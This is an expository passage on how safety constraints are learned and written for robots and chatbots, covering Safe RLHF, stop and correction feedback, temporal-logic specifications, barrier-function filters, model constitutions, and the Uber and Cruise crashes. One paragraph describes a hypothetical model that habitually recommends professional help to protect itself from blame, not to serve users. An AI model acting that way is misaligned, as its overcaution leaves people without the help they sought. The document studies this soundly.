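Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, tested this separation with answers from people. In two simulated tasks, a junction and a U-turn, people compared pairs of drives on how well they did the task, separately labelled each drive safe or unsafe, and gave an overall preference for each pair. The researchers trained one policy on the separate answers and another on the overall preferences. Human evaluators, who did not know which policy they were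 watching, rated 85% of the first policy's drives safe and 77% of the second's. With 30 drives per task, that is about 51 safe drives out of 60 against 46, a difference small enough to be chance.

Their larger experiments used synthetic answers computed from the true rewards and costs. The script counted a segment as safe if its cost stayed below a proportional share of the episode's allowance, so a "safe" segment could contain a violation. RLSF's rule would count such a segment as unsafe. A human judge would need to know which meaning of "safe" to apply.

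### Two judgments on each chatbot answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons at a large scale. People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers with a higher predicted reward. RLHF usually uses one reward model for everything, but Dai and colleagues split it into two models, both trained entirely on human judgments.

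Paid crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked several answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed, well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

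The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model Ĉ, in the way described above. The researchers first wrote the constraint as Ĉ ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt, but reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that. They replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise the average of R, subject to J_C = (average of Ĉ) + d ≤ 0

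The setting d makes the limit stricter or looser. To solve this problem, the training algorithm maximises R − λĈ, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. This looks like the penalty with a fixed weight, except that λ changes during training. The algorithm keeps a moving average of the cost model's output, raises λ when the average breaks the limit, and lowers it when there is room to spare. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take in images, gives the rule as

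ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ_C

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, an average half a point over the limit raises λ to 1.05, and an average half a point under lowers it to 0.95. The designer sets the limit, and training finds the weight. When Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 instead, each gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, according to ratings by the language model GPT-4.

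They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, in three rounds. Starting in the second round, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful.

Separating the questions also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Training reduced harm much less when the researchers used a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, relying on labels without comparisons. One likely reason is that a classifier does little to show which of two harmful answers is less bad, so it gives the model less guidance early in training, when many answers are harmful.

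The constraint is weak because Ĉ can be negative. If nine answers out of ten score −1 and the tenth scores +5, the average is −0.4, which meets the limit when d is zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. If costs were never negative, a cap on the average would also limit how often violations occur. The method therefore does not guarantee the fall to 2.45%, which was measured on one set of prompts. In the third round, the cost model also put about 14% of the test answers on the wrong side of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later variants, one of which replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

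### A stop signal

A supervisor watching the robot live can press a stop button. People usually press it before the harm happens, so a stop indicates danger in some later state.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability that the supervisor stops a robot that is in state s and following policy π:

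P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp( −α E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] )

The expectation is the total future cost that the supervisor foresees, with later costs discounted. α and γ describe the supervisor, and larger values of either mean earlier stops. Suppose the pan will touch the child for one time step, at a cost of 1, and α is 1. With γ = 0.8, the supervisor has a 10% chance of pressing stop ten steps before contact and a 40% chance three steps before. With γ = 0.98, the chance ten steps before contact is 56%.

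The same stop can therefore have different explanations. A cautious supervisor is about as likely to press the button ten steps before contact as a relaxed one is one step before. If the algorithm models a cautious supervisor as relaxed, it will place the danger too close to where the robot stopped and forbid safe states. The grandmother may also press stop because she wrongly expects the robot to go straight on when it is about to turn.

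The algorithm uses Bayesian inference to estimate the cost function that best explains where the stops occurred, treating episodes without a stop as evidence of safety. It then trains the robot to maximise reward minus estimated cost, so the constraint acts as a penalty rather than a hard limit.

Poletti and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among five hazards. After 100 interactions with a simulated teacher, it collected about five times the reward of the best of three ordinary agents. The test favored the agent because the teacher pressed stop according to the same formula that the agent assumed people follow.

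The researchers asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent and say whether and when they would stop it, but did not use the answers to train an agent. They compared stopping times for four of the videos. In three of these, the volunteers' typical stopping time was close to the model's for at least one of several values of γ. This supports the general shape of the model, but does not show that a single value of γ fits a person across situations.

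### A push in a better direction

A person can also correct the robot while it is moving, by pushing its arm or pressing a key. The size of a push is hard to interpret because people push too hard or too gently. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses only the direction of the correction.

The robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Its plan must satisfy a constraint built from features that a designer chose, with r unknown weights. The robot starts with a wide range of possible values for the weights and narrows it after every correction.

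Suppose the only unknown is how far the pan must stay from the child, and the robot's current guess is 1 metre. The robot adds a small margin and plans to pass at 1.2 metres. The grandmother pushes the arm away from the child. The algorithm assumes that her push improves the plan when both the task and safety are taken into account, so it rules out every limit below 1 metre. It also assumes that people correct a robot before it becomes unsafe. This means the plan at 1.2 metres must be safe, so the algorithm rules out every limit above 1.2 metres.

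The second assumption is risky. If the grandmother's real limit is 1.5 metres and she was slow to react, the algorithm deletes the correct value, and later corrections can't restore it because they only remove more of the range. Xie and colleagues provide an emergency stop for when the robot is already unsafe, but the person has to remember to use it.

With two or more unknown weights, the robot takes its next guess from the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining range. Any cut through that point removes at least a fraction 1/r of the volume. If V is the volume of the starting range, the number of corrections needed is therefore at most

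K = ln( v_r ρ^r / V ) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

where ρ is the radius of a ball of acceptable weights and v_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. For a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, the formula gives 16. (The researchers report 17, apparently because they left out v_r.) For a simulated two-jointed arm with five, it gives 69. The pendulum needed about 12 corrections on average and the arm 25 to 30, so the bound is cautious, but it grows quickly as the designer adds features. In both cases a program that knew the true constraint supplied the corrections.

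The bound holds only if the true constraint can be expressed with the designer's features and lies inside the starting range. If it lies outside the range, the robot's guesses drift towards the edge, and the algorithm can report that something is wrong.

Xie and colleagues then ran user studies with 15 students, who used a keyboard in two computer games to teach a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the student gave up. The success rate was 89.3% in both games, and successful trials took about 16 corrections on average. The students also pushed a real robot arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving past the sink. They succeeded in 84% of trials, with about seven corrections each. These are good results for people who were new to the system, although a trial counted as a success if the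 task was completed, even if the learned constraint was not correct everywhere.

In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept hitting the top edge and the students corrected it there. The learned boundary followed the top edge but missed the bottom one, and the researchers expect the drone to fail if somebody gives it a target below the gate. Corrections, like demonstrations, can therefore miss parts of a constraint that don't come up during training.

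### Answers from scripts and answers from people

A script that reads the true cost function makes no mistakes because it has access to the exact limit and every variable in the simulator, and it applies the same rule in every episode. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and that their method still needs testing with people.

People's judgments can be quite noisy. In Dai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers agreed on safety about two-thirds of the time. If every question had two possible answers, one of them right, and the workers made mistakes independently, that rate would mean each worker was right about 79% of the time.

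Errors on that scale could change which method works best. RLSF reduces the number of questions by not asking again about familiar states. One label per state is enough when a script provides the labels. When people provide them, one label in five might be wrong, and RLSF would seldom ask the repeat questions that could correct it. The classifier would smooth out some of the errors by averaging over similar states, but only an experiment could show how much. It might be better to ask fewer questions about new states and more about familiar ones.

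Eliminating hypotheses is even more sensitive to mistakes. With simulated corrections, Xie and colleagues' method reliably found the pendulum's constraint, but between 11% and 16% of the students' trials failed. The tasks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but the researchers name wrong corrections as the main reason for the failures. In one failed drone trial, a student pressed "up" at the start by mistake and could not recover.

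Researchers can imitate slips like that by adding random errors to a script. A mistake that most people share is harder to imitate. If nearly everyone thinks a pan is cool once it has stopped sizzling, their labels will agree, and the learned constraint will let the robot hand a child a pan that is still hot.

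## How do experts write safety specifications, and how do these fail?

A burns specialist can write down the temperature below which a pan is safe to touch, rather than judging it by its sizzle. To get that knowledge into a robot, safety engineers list the possible harms, work out how each could arise, write constraints to prevent them, and build a mechanism that makes the robot comply.

### From a hazard to a formula

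Fault tree analysis, a common method, starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. A burn happens when skin touches hot metal. The robot's arm might carry the pan into the child, the child might run into the pan, the gripper might slip, or the robot might hand over a pan that it has wrongly classed as cold. Engineers then split each of these causes again. For example, the robot might misjudge the temperature because its thermal camera has failed or because a tea towel covers the metal. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work in the other direction, taking one component at a time and working out what would happen if it broke.

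Some causes call for better hardware, such as a gripper with more friction. Others call for a constraint on what the robot does. Engineers can write one in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time. The rule that a hot pan must stay at least a metre from the child becomes

□_[0,60] ( T > 50 → d ≥ 1 )

Here T is the pan's temperature in degrees Celsius, and d is its distance from the child in metres. The square, □, means "always", and the numbers after it limit this to the next 60 seconds, the time that the engineers allow for a delivery. The arrow means "if … then". So at every moment in the next 60 seconds, if the pan is hotter than 50 °C, it must be at least a metre from the child. (The 50 stands in for a figure that the burns specialist would supply.)

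No robot could guarantee this, because the child can walk up to the pan. The engineers therefore add a stopping rule for that case:

□_[0,60] ( (T > 50 ∧ d < 1) → ◇_[0,0.5] □_[0,5] (v = 0) )

Here v is the gripper's speed, ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "at some moment". Whenever the pan is hot and the child is less than a metre away, the arm must stop within half a second and then stay still for five seconds. An arm that brakes at 2 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is moving at 1 metre per second or slower.

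An arm that never leaves the stove satisfies both formulas. To rule that out, engineers add a requirement that the robot make progress, such as ◇_[0,60] (pan on table). The requirements can then conflict. If the child sits down in the only route to the table, the robot cannot satisfy all of them.

A rule in English, such as "stop if the child comes close", is easier to read than a formula but leaves open how close, how soon and for how long. Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos (2015) argue in *VISPEC* that such ambiguity leads development teams to misunderstand one another, and that a formula also lets engineers use automatic testing and verification tools.

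### Making the robot comply

By the time the pan is a metre from the child, it may be moving too fast to stop. Engineers therefore have to compute the states from which the robot can still obey the rule, which are those outside the backward reachable tube. One method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, gives strong guarantees, but *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the amount of computation required limits its use on many complex systems.

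A cheaper approach uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. For the pan, h = d − 1. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If u is the speed at which the arm moves the pan towards a child who is sitting still, this becomes u ≤ α(d − 1). With α set to 1 per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second from 1.5 metres away and up to 0.1 metres per second from 1.1 metres away, and it must stop at one metre.

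A safety filter applies the limit to every command. It takes the speed that the robot's ordinary controller has requested, u_wanted, and replaces it with the closest permitted one:

u_safe = argmin over u of (u − u_wanted)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the controller requests 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter reduces the arm's speed to 0.5. If the controller requests 0.3, the filter leaves the speed unchanged. The filter works whether or not the controller has detected the danger, which is useful because some of the models that Chang and colleagues tested identified a danger and caused the harm anyway.

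The limit works only if the arm can brake hard enough to stay within it. With α set to 5, the arm may travel at 1 metre per second when it is 1.2 metres from the child, but it would then have to slow at 5 metres per second squared to stay within the limit. An arm that can slow at only 2 metres per second squared would stop 95 centimetres from the child.

Chun and colleagues work on a way around this problem. Engineers choose a small set of states that are certainly safe, such as the arm at rest with the pan over the counter, and a backup controller that can keep the robot there. The filter predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over, and allows only commands that leave enough time to reach the safe set without breaking the limit. If the backup controller moves too gently or the safe set is very small, the filter produces false prohibitions, because it rejects states from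 which a more forceful manoeuvre could have reached safety. Chun and colleagues therefore compute a larger safe set and a controller for it. Their proofs apply to the equations of motion, which must be polynomials or polynomial approximations. In practice the filter also checks only a limited number of future moments, which they assume are close enough together, and it does not help if the cameras have missed the child.

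### Firm rules for language models

Companies that build language models write their constraints in ordinary language, inside longer documents about how the models should behave, because nobody can express "do not help anyone make a nerve agent" as a distance that shrinks at a certain rate.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, compares firm rules with judgment. Firm rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate into behaving badly. But they often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when errors would be very harmful, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. A request for help with a nerve agent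 plausibly meets all three conditions.

Most of Claude's constitution concerns judgment, but it also contains "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do. Claude is supposed to weigh its other priorities against one another. A hard constraint holds even if somebody has convinced Claude that ethics requires breaking it.

Askell and colleagues also keep such rules few because they currently think that training a model on even a narrow behaviour often affects it broadly, a concern that does not apply to a filter on a robot arm. Suppose a model learns always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this does not serve the user. It might then put protecting itself from blame ahead of helping people in other situations too. They also consider excessive caution as real a risk as harmfulness, so false prohibitions count against a rule here as they do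 in the kitchen.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company's own instructions rank above those of developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions rank above users'. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, but only within limits set by OpenAI's platform-level rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies this ranking by arguing that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.

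Firm rules make up the smaller part of both documents. Anthropic uses its constitution in training and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it. A model that has learned a hard constraint imperfectly may break it, whereas the filter on the arm changes a forbidden command regardless of what the controller has learned.

### A hazard that the software left out

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted her path correctly (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

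The software predicted movements partly from the goal it assigned to each type of object. For a vehicle, the usual goal was to continue along its lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal, so the software had no default prediction that one would cross there. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. It classed her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions. As she steadily crossed the road, it therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane.

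Uber knew about jaywalking on the route, which its test cars had driven about 50,000 times, because operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from crosswalks. The operators' training covered this hazard but the software's assumptions did not, so the company relied on the person in the driver's seat to respond to it. The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

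Here, some people in the organisation knew about the danger, and others wrote software that took no account of it. Such failures may be more typical than ones caused by a hazard nobody had thought of. Foreseeing this danger required no special training, since almost anybody who has walked around a city knows that people cross where they shouldn't.

### A rule in the wrong situation

The Uber software also had an explicit rule for emergencies in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

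Uber reasonably wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. But in Tempe the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It waited a second before gently slowing the car, which was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the woman. Under this rule, the car responded least forcefully to the most severe emergencies. Even without the delay, braking that built up at the permitted rate would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength.

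In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, but it struck her, ran over her and stopped. Under the rule described in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would then either stay put or pull over out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres).

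Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the cause and filed Exponent's analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent identified the car's mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement. A mapping error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it stay, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane. On this account, the main problem was the information the rule received.

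Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, thinks the rule was also at fault. The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Getting out of traffic usually reduces that risk, but not when a person is under the car. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should stay still until the position of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone underneath, and should also wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging the woman.

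Koopman has the stronger argument. Maps and collision sensors will sometimes be wrong, so a rule that is safe only when they are right needs another safeguard. But stopped cars also cause problems. Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. When most complaints are about rules that forbid safe actions, a company has an incentive to accept rules that permit more unsafe ones.

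Koopman also notes that the robotaxi's driving was inconsistent with a written rule. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect them. While the woman was crossing in front of it, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She did leave its lane in time, but oncoming traffic then trapped her in the next one, where the other driver hit her. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, also identified two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

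Some Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash, with phrases such as "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The crash shows why, since the pull-over rule did the most harm in the scenario that seemed unreasonable.

### A formula that means something else

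Engineers can also choose the right rule and write it down wrongly. If they leave □_[0,5] out of the kitchen robot's stopping rule, they get

□_[0,60] ( (T > 50 ∧ d < 1) → ◇_[0,0.5] (v = 0) )

This requires the arm to stop but not to stay stopped. An arm that paused for an instant and then carried the pan past the child would satisfy it, much as the Cruise car came to a stop and then set off again. Rearranging the formula causes a different problem:

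◇_[0,60] (T > 50 ∧ d < 1) → ◇_[0,0.5] (v = 0)

The half second is now counted from the start of the delivery instead of from the child's approach, so an arm that is at rest when the delivery begins has already complied.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people notice when a specification permits something it should not. The 62 adult participants included 13 who were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it. On average they answered 45% correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random.

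Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted ones that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once they find one winning plan, although a specification is valid only if every plan it allows wins. An engineer who approves a formula after picturing one safe delivery could miss a false permission in the same way.

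Participants familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28). They were also very confident, and about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot explain the whole difficulty.

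Siu and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages don't transfer directly to engineering practice. The task was new to all participants, half of the specifications were invalid, and formal-methods specialists don't necessarily practise checking specifications by hand. But earlier studies also found that trained people had trouble with specifications. In one study they review, students on a specification course correctly interpreted 89% of symbols in the specification language Z but only 63% of incomplete operations. Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, none had tested the claim by asking people other than the authors to interpret the specifications.

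Better tools might reduce the errors. VISPEC lets people build a formula from templates and pictures of how a signal should behave. Hoxha and colleagues report that users wrote accurate specifications with it, whether or not they had experience with system requirements. But the study does not establish how much the tool helps, because they did not test people writing the same formulas by hand. They assumed that non-experts would fail at this and left testing experts for later work.

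An engineer can also ask a language model to translate an English rule into a formula. This may prevent a misplaced bracket, but the model still has to fill in whatever the English left open. If the model translates "during a delivery" as 60 seconds, and the robot takes 70 because it waits for the child, the constraint lapses ten seconds before the delivery ends. Somebody has to notice this mistake, and having the model translate the formula back into English may not be enough, since the participants in Siu and colleagues' study did no better with text than with formulas.

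### Inspecting and correcting a written rule

Defenders of explicit specifications can accept all this and still argue that people can find, describe and correct the fault when such a rule fails. Investigators could separate the discarded tracking history in Uber's software from the rule about emergency braking. Uber later changed both. The revised software keeps an object's history when its class changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can only make a collision less severe. Cruise described the fault in its own system in a few sentences, recalled 950 driving systems and wrote an update that, it says, would have kept the car still after it hit the woman.

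More test driving might not have revealed the fault in time. Cruise estimated that its system could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Cruise's filing, its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of such a collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%. Cruise made its estimate only after the car had dragged somebody, by reviewing past driving data and simulating comparable crashes. It could do this because it knew by then which decision to examine.

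Engineers can do some of this work before an accident by having a computer search for a run that satisfies a formula and still ends in harm. For the faulty stopping rule, it might find a delivery in which the arm pauses beside the child and then swings the pan forward. An engineer who missed that possibility in the formula could recognise it at once in an animation, and so could someone with no engineering training. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside a specification. They also reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged single runs against formulas. People in that study were right more often than participants in Siu and colleagues' own, but they also had more training and fewer answers to choose from.

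Anyone can also read a hard constraint for a language model and compare it with an answer the model has given. But the constraint is harder to test, because no program can search every possible conversation and people may disagree about whether a particular answer breaks the rule.

Even a correct formula can fail if its inputs are wrong. In the kitchen, trained vision models would probably supply the distance d, and they would have to identify the child. If they classified the child as a chair, a rule about the distance between a pan and a child would give no protection. The Uber software never recognised the woman in front of the car as a pedestrian, and the Cruise software lost track of the woman under the car.

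## Who can tell what is unsafe?

A grandmother's "no" and an engineer's formula both begin as somebody's judgment that an action is dangerous. Making that judgment well takes three abilities: predicting what the action will cause, recognising that the result is harmful, and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a robot swings a hot pan over a child's head. Prediction means working out where the pan will be in half a second and how likely the gripper is to slip. Recognition means knowing how badly hot oil burns a toddler's skin. Deciding how much risk is acceptable means judging whether having a robot carry the dinner is worth one spill in a million deliveries.

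People can have one of these abilities without the others. A robotics engineer may know the arm's stopping distance to the centimetre but not how hot metal must be to injure a toddler. The grandmother recognises a burn as well as anybody but may badly misjudge how quickly the arm can brake.

### Predicting what a machine will do

Research in cognitive science suggests that people watching objects move run a rough mental simulation of what will happen next. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee et al., 2018) uses this idea to model a person who supervises several robots and steps in when one seems about to hit something. The supervisor's beliefs about how the robots move, which may be wrong, determine which states look safe to her. These states make up her mental safe set.

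The kitchen robot gives a simple version of the model. If the arm moves the pan at speed v towards a child who is sitting still at distance d, and it can brake at a rate a, the closest the pan will come is

V = d − v²/(2a)

The pan is in the backward reachable tube when V is zero or less. The supervisor uses her own guess at the braking rate, a_S, and wants some margin, μ. She therefore steps in when

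d − v²/(2a_S) ≤ μ

Suppose the arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared, but she thinks it can brake at only 1, and she wants 20 centimetres to spare. If the pan is moving at 1 metre per second, she will press stop when it is 70 centimetres away. A robot that had noticed the child would have braked at 25 centimetres, so her intervention was unnecessary. The full model also includes random variation in her timing and disturbances that push the robot off course.

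An algorithm can infer her beliefs from her interventions. Suppose she stops the pan 70 centimetres from an obstacle when it is moving at 1 metre per second, and 2.2 metres away when it is moving at 2 metres per second. If she believes that the arm brakes at 1 metre per second squared, she left a margin of 20 centimetres both times. If she believes it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, she left 45 centimetres the first time and 1.2 metres the second. The algorithm assumes that she aims for a constant margin, so it picks the first explanation. The robots then adopt her boundary and turn away from obstacles before she begins to worry. If a robot crosses the boundary, she can conclude that it has not detected the obstacle.

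McPherson and colleagues tested this with simulated cars. Twelve people aged 18 to 29 took part, and the analysis covers eleven of them. Each person steered a car by keyboard for a minute, then watched cars drive toward obstacles and chose when to step in. In the main task, they supervised a team of cars crossing a screen with ten obstacles on it. The cars detected and avoided obstacles 80% of the time, and otherwise the participant had to remove the obstacle before the car hit it. Participants lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, which discouraged guessing.

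When the cars turned away at the last safe moment, participants intervened needlessly an average of 12.54 times per trial. When the cars used the participant's own mental safe set, the average fell to 7.31 (p = 0.0328, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the method had no effect). With a third team of cars, which treated every obstacle as twice its real size, the average was 4.68. The difference between the second and third teams was not significant, and participants did not clearly prefer either. They also did not report significantly more trust in the cars that used their mental safe set than in the cars that turned at the last moment.

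The experiment therefore gives little reason to learn each supervisor's beliefs when keeping a wide safety margin would be enough. It gives stronger support to the underlying model, which used interventions from the earlier phase to predict that needless interventions would fall to 55% of the original number. They fell to 58%.

Those earlier interventions also show how well lay people predict. Of 440 interventions, 397 (about 90%) came while the car could still have avoided the obstacle without help, partly because the participants wanted a margin. The other 43 came when the car was already too close to turn away.

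### When people overrate a robot

These figures may overstate how well lay people judge safety, because McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose learned boundary would have let the cars leave the true safe set. They did this to enforce their assumption that a supervisor never overestimates a robot's agility, since she does not want it to be unsafe. But a person who wants a robot to be safe can still be wrong about how sharply it turns.

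A fixed margin makes up for this mistake only at low speeds. Suppose the grandmother thinks the arm can brake at 4 metres per second squared, twice its real rate, and still wants 20 centimetres to spare. At 1 metre per second, she presses stop when the pan is about 33 centimetres away, which is soon enough. At 2 metres per second, she presses it at 70 centimetres, but the arm needs a metre to stop. The pan is still moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it reaches the child.

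A robot that adopted her boundary would make the same mistake. It could instead obey whichever boundary was more cautious at each moment, hers or the one engineers had calculated from its measured braking rate. Her mistakes could then stop the robot from doing something safe, but they couldn't let it do anything the engineers' boundary forbids. This works only where engineers have an accurate model of the robot and know what it has to avoid.

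*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes how people quickly and largely automatically infer a robot's abilities from its appearance and manner, and warns that overestimating those abilities can lead to unexpected contact. A friendly face and five-fingered hands may therefore lead people to overestimate how well a humanoid robot can stop. People may also extend trust from one task to another, for example by assuming that a robot that grasps objects reliably will also hand them over safely.

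People's decisions to intervene also depend on more than their predictions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports an experiment in which people stepped in less often as their trust in a robot grew, and needed more trust to let it handle a glass than to let it handle less fragile objects. If the grandmother waits longer to press stop after a month of perfect deliveries, an algorithm that attributes her timing only to her beliefs about the brakes will infer that she now thinks the brakes are better.

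*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied what people do when a home healthcare robot contradicts a human's memory. Participants tended to follow the robot, and many did so even when they suspected a malfunction or interference by a third party. The study concerned the robot's advice rather than its movement, but the same deference would be worrying in someone responsible for pressing a robot's stop button.

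Specialists have an obvious advantage when they can measure what matters, as an engineer can measure braking on a test rig. The advantage is less clear when they have to estimate how often something happens. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, asked insurance underwriters and university students about the chances of dying from various causes. Both groups ranked the risks quite well but had trouble judging how much they differed in size. Wright and colleagues knew of only one earlier test of this kind, in which 15 experts came closer to the true annual death rates than lay people did. Accuracy about size matters for a robot because a ranking of dangers does not show which ones are too great to accept.

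### Recognising harm in a conversation

Lay people are very good at recognising some harms, such as those in Chang and colleagues' household scenes. Conversations with chatbots are harder to judge because the harm is rarely visible and people disagree about what counts as harm.

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared crowd raters with trust-and-safety specialists, the people who typically write a company's safety guidelines and oversee its evaluations. Both groups judged 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A diverse group of 123 US crowd raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation against 16 criteria, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and company policy. Wang and colleagues dropped 19 raters whose answers looked careless, leaving 104.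 The specialists gave each conversation one overall label and a reason.

| | Specialists: safe | Specialists: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

When the crowd majority and the specialists disagreed, the crowd was usually more lenient. It passed 60% of the conversations that the specialists called unsafe, and objected to only 8% of those that the specialists called safe. If the specialists were right, a constraint that reproduced the majority's verdicts would permit many unsafe conversations.

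But the specialists may not have been measuring danger. In one conversation, a user talked excitedly about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July, and the chatbot joined in and wished the user a good time. The specialists called this unsafe because it discussed regulated goods. It is hard to see how the reply put anyone in danger, though a company might sensibly want its chatbot to avoid the subject, since fireworks do injure people and American laws on them vary from state to state.

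The pattern of agreement partly supports this suspicion. Of the five categories, the crowd and the specialists agreed least on company policy, which covered matters such as endorsing brands and celebrities. They scored 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both groups cited company policy about equally often, but for different conversations, as would happen if the crowd were guessing at rules that only the specialists knew well. Agreement on harmful content was higher, at 0.31, but still low, so policy can't be the whole explanation.

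Some of the remaining disagreement involved harms that the raters may not have noticed. The specialists cited bias about inherited characteristics more than twice as often as the crowd did (24.6% against 11.6%), and bias about gender or sexuality about four times as often. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied enthusiastically. The specialists called this unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latino raters and 59% of Asian raters, but only 44% of White raters. Across all the conversations, the racial groups agreed with the specialists to a similar extent, so this example is not typical, but it suggests that people can learn to recognise a harm from their own history as well as from training.

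People sometimes learn to recognize what is unsafe better from experience than from formal training. Wang and colleagues cite a study of Twitter images in which community members identified gang-related items that graduate students in social work had missed, despite the students' specific training on gangs.

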